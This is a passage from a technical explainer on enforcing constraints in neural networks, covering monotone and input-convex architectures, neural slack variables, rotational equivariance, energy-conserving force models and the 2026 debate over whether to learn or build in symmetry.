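At x = 1, the slope of the last term is N(1) − N(1) − N′(1) + N′(1) = 0, so the total slope is s. On a square, the factor x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is zero along all four sides, and on a disc of radius 1 the factor can be 1 − x² − y². For an irregular shape, a suitable factor and a fixed function with the right edge values are both harder to find.

The boundary conditions are a hard constraint, but the differential equation is a soft one because it stays in the loss as a squared residual. Lagaris and colleagues used networks with 10 hidden units, trained at 10 points for problems in one variable and 100 points for problems in two. Errors between the training points were about as small as errors at them. The solutions were smooth, and the tests did not include a version that used penalties to enforce the boundary conditions.

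### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. The standard construction uses non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. Raising the input then cannot lower any number in the first layer, so it cannot lower any in the second, and so on up to the output. To keep the weights non-negative during gradient descent, a program can compute each one as the square of an unrestricted number.

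In the land-cover example, the designer would reverse the sign of the near-infrared brightness before feeding it in, so that water's logit never rises as the brightness increases. With a softmax on top, the forest and cropland logits must also never fall as the brightness increases, because the water share depends on them too. The remaining inputs can have any effect if they pass through an ordinary network first.

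With ReLU, the simple construction loses a lot of expressive power. ReLU is convex, and non-negative weights preserve convexity, so the output can rise ever more steeply but can never level off. It cannot represent a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Negative weights in pairs can:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

is 0 for negative x, equal to x between 0 and 1, and 1 beyond that. Each negative weight reverses the direction of change, and two reversals cancel out. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, describe constrained monotonic neural networks, a design from 2023, as pairing sign restrictions in this way. Sigmoids level off too, but their slopes nearly vanish for large inputs, which slows the training of deep networks.

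### Convex networks

Input-convex networks, which Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in 2017, make the output a convex function of the input. They use convex, increasing activations and non-negative weights between hidden layers. Each layer stays convex in the input because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is an increasing convex function of a convex function. Weights that act directly on the input can have either sign because linear functions are convex.

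If the input feeds only the first layer, the output of a ReLU network of this kind has a fixed lower bound, because the last layer adds non-negative numbers to a constant. Such a network cannot represent y = x for all x. Connecting the input to every layer removes this limit and lets the network compute the maximum of any number of linear functions, one at a time. If m is the maximum so far and l is the next linear function, the new maximum is l + ReLU(m − l), in which m has a positive weight. On a bounded region, the maximum of enough tangents can approximate any continuous convex function arbitrarily well, so a large enough network can too.

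### Neural slack variables

Monotone and convex architectures cover only a few kinds of shape. For the others, Wiedemann and colleagues propose a new soft constraint. To make a function f monotone, they train it alongside a second network s whose output is always positive. The loss includes half the squared difference between the slope f′(x) and s(x), averaged over a grid of points.

The method addresses a weakness of ordinary penalties, which are zero wherever the constraint holds. If the slope at some point is 0.02, a penalty has no effect there, and the next training step can pull the slope below zero to fit the data. If s is 0.05 at that point, the new term pulls the slope upward. The second network is small and rarely matches the slope exactly, so this pull continues even when no violations remain.

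They tested the method on 100 noisy points from a curve with a slight downward stretch in the middle, so the data conflicted with the constraint. Each method ran from 100 random starts, and the team checked the slope at 10,000 points:

| Method | Runs without a violation | Average error on the training points |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 2 | 0.091 |
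| Multipliers with an added penalty | 73 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotone architecture | 100 | 0.085 |

The monotone architecture had the lowest error of the constrained methods and took 28 seconds per run, compared with 45 for slack variables. When the main network used sine activations, which can follow finer detail, slack variables reached a lower error of 0.071 without violations, compared with 0.081 for the monotone architecture. These errors were measured on noisy training points, so part of the gain could come from fitting the noise.

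On convex functions, the soft method had no violations with two inputs, some with three, and violations in every run with four or five, because the same 10,000 training points were spread more thinly over a larger space. Input-convex networks stayed convex throughout but had larger errors for every number of inputs.

The case for slack variables is strongest when no architecture enforces the constraint satisfactorily. Option prices, for example, must not allow a riskless profit. This requirement limits several slopes and curvatures at once, and existing architectures that guarantee it fit market data poorly. On 251 days of Nasdaq-100 options, slack variables left no measured violations and gave a lower error than a penalty or learned multipliers. Wiedemann and colleagues still recommend a built-in constraint wherever one is available, because checking a constraint on a grid of points does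 not guarantee that it holds between them.

### Equivariance

Some outputs should change with the input. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. A function f is equivariant under rotations if f(Rx) = R f(x) for every input x and every rotation R. Invariance is the special case where the output stays the same, as a molecule's energy does when the molecule rotates.

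If the output must stay the same under only a few rotations, averaging the network's outputs over them is enough. Suppose a network should return the same land-cover shares for a satellite image in any of four orientations. Running it on all four and averaging the results gives exactly the same shares each time, because turning the image only changes the order of the four terms. The averaged shares still sum to one, but this takes four times as much computation. Three-dimensional space has infinitely many rotations, so averaging over a finite set of them generally makes the output only approximately the same.

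Equivariant layers avoid the averaging. The simplest ones give each atom a weighted sum of the arrows pointing to its neighbours. The weights can come from any network that receives only distances, which rotation doesn't change. The arrows rotate with the molecule, so the sum does too. EGNN (2021) works this way.

Arrows lose information in symmetrical surroundings. If an atom has six identical neighbours at equal distances, above, below and on four sides, the weighted sum of the arrows is always zero. Networks such as MACE and eSEN therefore add finer descriptions of direction, up to some maximum order. An arrow has order 1, and a description of order L takes 2L + 1 numbers. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that, for the six neighbours, the lowest-order nonzero description above order 0 has order 4. Multiplying descriptions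 of orders 1 to 3 together doesn't help, because they are all zero.

Abbott and colleagues showed this problem using MACE on a gold crystal whose atoms have nearly this symmetry. They trained it on one arrangement of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. When a quantity needed a higher order than the network carried, but products of lower orders could still produce it, MACE fitted the training arrangement but often did no better than predicting zero on the others. With a high enough order, it did well on both. But the computation can grow as the sixth power of the maximum order L, so few networks go beyond order 4.

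### Forces from a learned energy

A network can predict an invariant energy and compute the force on each atom as minus the gradient of that energy with respect to the atom's position. The forces then rotate with the atoms, so the network doesn't need equivariant layers. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about models of atoms in general. For example, suppose two atoms at a distance r have the energy (r − 1)². If the first is at the origin and the second is at (1.2, 0), the force on the second is (−0.4, 0). Turning the pair by 90 degrees moves the second atom to (0, 1.2) and changes the force to (0, −0.4), which is the original force turned by 90 degrees.

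These forces also conserve energy. The learned energy falls by as much as the atoms' kinetic energy rises, so their sum stays constant except for errors due to finite time steps.

However, *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports that computing the slopes takes two to three times as long as computing the energy alone. Several recent models therefore skip the energy and predict forces directly. Such forces can be perfectly equivariant and still fail to conserve energy. For example, the force 0.01 × (−y, x) pushes a particle around the origin and rotates correctly with the scene, but a particle that circles at a distance of 1 gains about 0.063 units of energy on every lap.

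Bigi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on liquid water, using the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which has no built-in rotational symmetry. Predicting forces directly was also less accurate, with an average error of 24.8 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, compared with 19.4 for forces computed from an energy.

In simulations of water that started at about 300 kelvin, the temperature stayed steady when the forces were derived from a predicted energy. When the network predicted the forces directly, the temperature rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and many simulations run for hundreds of picoseconds. Forces derived from an energy have a symmetric matrix of derivatives with respect to atomic positions. For the direct forces, the asymmetric part of this matrix was only 0.4% of the whole. The water heated ten times as fast with a general-purpose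 model called ORB.

Simulations often use a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. A strong thermostat acting on every atom kept the average temperature right but slowed the molecules' movement about fivefold, which cancels the gain in simulation speed. A thermostat that rescaled all the velocities together left the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold and the oxygen atoms about 10 degrees too hot.

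To remedy this, Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. One network predicts an energy and direct forces. The simulation runs on the direct forces but corrects them at every eighth step with forces computed from the energy's slopes. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation, and the method was only about 20% slower than using direct forces alone. Training can also begin with direct forces and switch to the energy later, which shortens it considerably.

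### Why Hamiltonian networks work

Hamiltonian neural networks apply the same idea to whole mechanical systems. They learn the energy H as a function of the positions q and momenta p, and compute the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a unit mass on a unit spring, H = q²/2 + p²/2, so Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. The learned H stays constant along the predicted motion for any network weights, because the contributions to dH/dt from the changes in q and p cancel.

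Hamiltonian neural networks predict the motion of pendulums much better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly. Many researchers attributed this advantage to energy conservation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* by examining the networks' built-in assumptions separately.

Among models with equally accurate predictions, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than the others. They conserve their own learned energy, which can drift from the true energy even if its slopes are nearly right, because small errors in slope add up. Adding a penalty that pushed a neural ODE towards Hamiltonian structure gave no real benefit either. A much simpler constraint helped, which was to make position change at the rate given by the velocity, so that the network only has to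 learn the acceleration. With this constraint, neural ODEs came close to Hamiltonian networks and matched them on many systems. A gap remained for pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration.

The next tests used simulated robots, whose energy changes through motors, friction and contact with the ground. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, and the version that learned only accelerations did best. But on two of three further mechanical systems, the plain neural ODE beat both alternatives.

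The link between position and velocity is also a hard constraint, so these results favour building in a simple rule that is always true over a stricter one that may be false. They don't contradict the water experiments, because Gruver and colleagues measured how closely predictions followed particular trajectories. In a water simulation the exact trajectory hardly matters, but the temperature has to stay stable, and conserving even a slightly wrong energy keeps it stable.

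### Built-in symmetry against more data

A network can also learn a symmetry from data. For rotational symmetry, data augmentation rotates each training example at random and rotates the correct answer to match. This is a soft constraint, since the network may still treat two orientations slightly differently.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how rigid objects fall and collide in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. Rotating the objects without rotating gravity breaks the symmetry, so they supplied gravity's direction as an input that rotates with the scene. The equivariant transformer was far more accurate when trained on small datasets. Data augmentation closed this gap for the ordinary transformer, provided that training repeated the data thousands of times.

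Even with practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every amount of computation, over a thousandfold range. The fitted curves imply that the ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. However, these comparisons count theoretical operations, not training time. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the benefit could disappear in practice.

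Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and measured how quickly the loss falls as computation increases:

| Network | Directional information | Scaling exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw arrows, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
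| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant, order 2 or higher | 0.403 | 60% |

Measuring hours of computer time gave the same ranking. Training the unconstrained network with an added loss term for five rotated copies of each molecule took six times as much computation and left the exponent unchanged.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave symmetry for the model to discover, but their results seem to support a narrower claim. EGNN is exactly equivariant, yet its exponent is only slightly higher than the unconstrained network's. The large gains come from GemNet-OC and eSEN, which also describe the geometry in more detail. Raising eSEN's maximum order from 2 to 4 improved its exponent too, although both versions have exact symmetry. The unconstrained network was also a fairly weak baseline. It got worse with added depth, and the team left out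 ordinary transformers because training them was unstable.

### AlphaFold 3 and unconstrained models

The best-known move away from equivariance is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. AlphaFold 2 built each structure from rotating frames attached to the protein's building blocks. AlphaFold 3 replaced this with a diffusion module, a network that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). The module works on raw coordinates without equivariant layers and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

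The AlphaFold 3 team gives two reasons for dropping built-in rotational symmetry. Removing most of the old module's complexity had reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly, and the module's frames were awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialized tools in all but one of the categories tested. A leading system can therefore do without built-in rotational symmetry, but this result doesn't show that dropping it helped, because the team changed much else at the same time. Most of the network works on relations between pairs of building blocks, so orientation matters mainly in the final module.

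Some symmetries are much harder to learn than others. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each one to a resolution of 0.1 Å:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
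| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotations counts only the directions in which one distant atom can lie. Including turns about that direction would multiply the figure by about 250, making it larger than the figure for shifts, so the count alone cannot explain why networks learn rotations so well. Bigi and colleagues also point out that large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Almost all current models of atoms build in the constraints for renumbering and shifts, and developers disagree mainly about whether to build in those for rotations and energy conservation.

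In tests on large datasets, PET could be both faster and more accurate than constrained models, although training it from scratch often took more passes through the data. Small errors under rotation are also easy to control, because a simulation can randomly reorient the atoms before every step so that the errors do not build up in one direction.

Abbott and colleagues extended PET to quantities that change under rotation in more complicated ways, such as the response of a molecule to an electric field. The extended model matched or beat published reference models with less computation, and used less memory than the equivariant ones. Its symmetry violations shrank as the model grew. Averaging several separately trained models also reduced the violations by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of models, so averaging four roughly halves them. The remaining violations made little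 difference to most of the measurable quantities they derived.

Learned symmetry is less reliable elsewhere. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) studies images in which each object can change size independently. Data augmentation helped networks outline the objects more consistently, but not reliably enough, even when training also penalized inconsistent outlines.

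### Where the question stands in 2026

The debate over rotations is still open. *Six Open Questions* notes that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear once comparisons account for the extra parameters it brings, and that there is little clear evidence on whether equivariance makes training harder. Much of the current work on equivariant models tries to reduce the computing time and memory they need. For example, *TrimSO(2)* (2026) aims to train them faster and with less memory. *E2Former-V3* (2026) presents another equivariant model of atoms. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) seeks a compromise by making the degree of symmetry adjustable.

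Building rotational symmetry into the architecture makes the most sense when data are scarce, when a small asymmetry would spoil the result, or when nobody will check the finished model's symmetry. With tens of millions of training structures and a need for fast predictions, an unconstrained network trained with augmentation is now a serious alternative, and its errors under rotation are easy to measure. Predicting forces directly, instead of deriving them from a predicted energy, is riskier because no simple augmentation can train a network to conserve energy, and the resulting errors are harder to detect and correct. For long simulations, forces should still come from an energy, at least every few steps.
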